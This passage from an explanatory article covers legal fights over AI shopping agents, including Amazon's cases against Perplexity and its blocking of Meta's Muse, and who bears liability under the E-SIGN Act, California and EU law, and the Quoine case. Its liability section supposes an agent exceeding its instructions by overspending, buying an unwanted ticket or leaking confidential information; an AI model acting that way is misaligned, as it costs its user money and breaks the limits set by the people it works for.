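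Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then continued in the lower court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. If Amazon can show that those servers connected directly to its store, the reasoning in the August ruling may no longer protect Perplexity.

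Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the day before. People who sent Muse to shop saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. According to Constantin, both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords. But it was customers who accepted Amazon's conditions, so a breach may be easier to prove against Ana than against the company that built her agent.

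Amazon says that agents should "operate openly" and respect a store's decision about whether to take part. It compares them to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants. Openness is easy to defend, particularly when an agent spends money, but the right to refuse is more doubtful because Amazon has its own reasons to refuse. Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to protect its advertising from a competitor. If the law required agents to identify themselves but let stores refuse them without limit, large stores could reserve their customers for their own assistants.

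### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions?

Flanagan asks who is responsible if an agent goes over budget, buys something its user told it not to buy, or gives away confidential information. Courts mostly have to answer with laws written for other situations. Under the E-SIGN Act, a US federal law from 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act doesn't define when an action is attributable, so courts have to decide that using older rules about authority.

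Suppose Ana signed a grant that let her agent spend up to $600, and it bought the $580 ticket she didn't want. The airline checked the grant, so it can reasonably say she authorised the purchase. If the agent had paid $900 and the airline could have checked the limit but didn't, Ana would have a much better case. Verifiable grants would therefore probably shift losses towards whoever fails to check them.

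Ana might try to recover the money from the travel company instead, though her contract may limit what the company owes her. A California law in force since January 2026 would prevent the company, like anyone else who develops, modifies or uses AI, from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company could still argue that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the loss.

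Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, makers of defective software will be liable for injuries, damaged property and lost data. The rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, but they won't cover Ana's loss, which is purely financial. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to prove fault when AI causes harm, but withdrew it in 2025.

A Singaporean case shows how a court might handle a mistaken trade between two programs. In 2017 a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led automated traders to exchange coins at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2, the trader that had gained from them, sued. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the contracts were binding. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer had known and intended,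 because the program could do only what he had written. Nobody writes out an AI model's decisions in advance, so a court would need some other way to decide whose knowledge counts.
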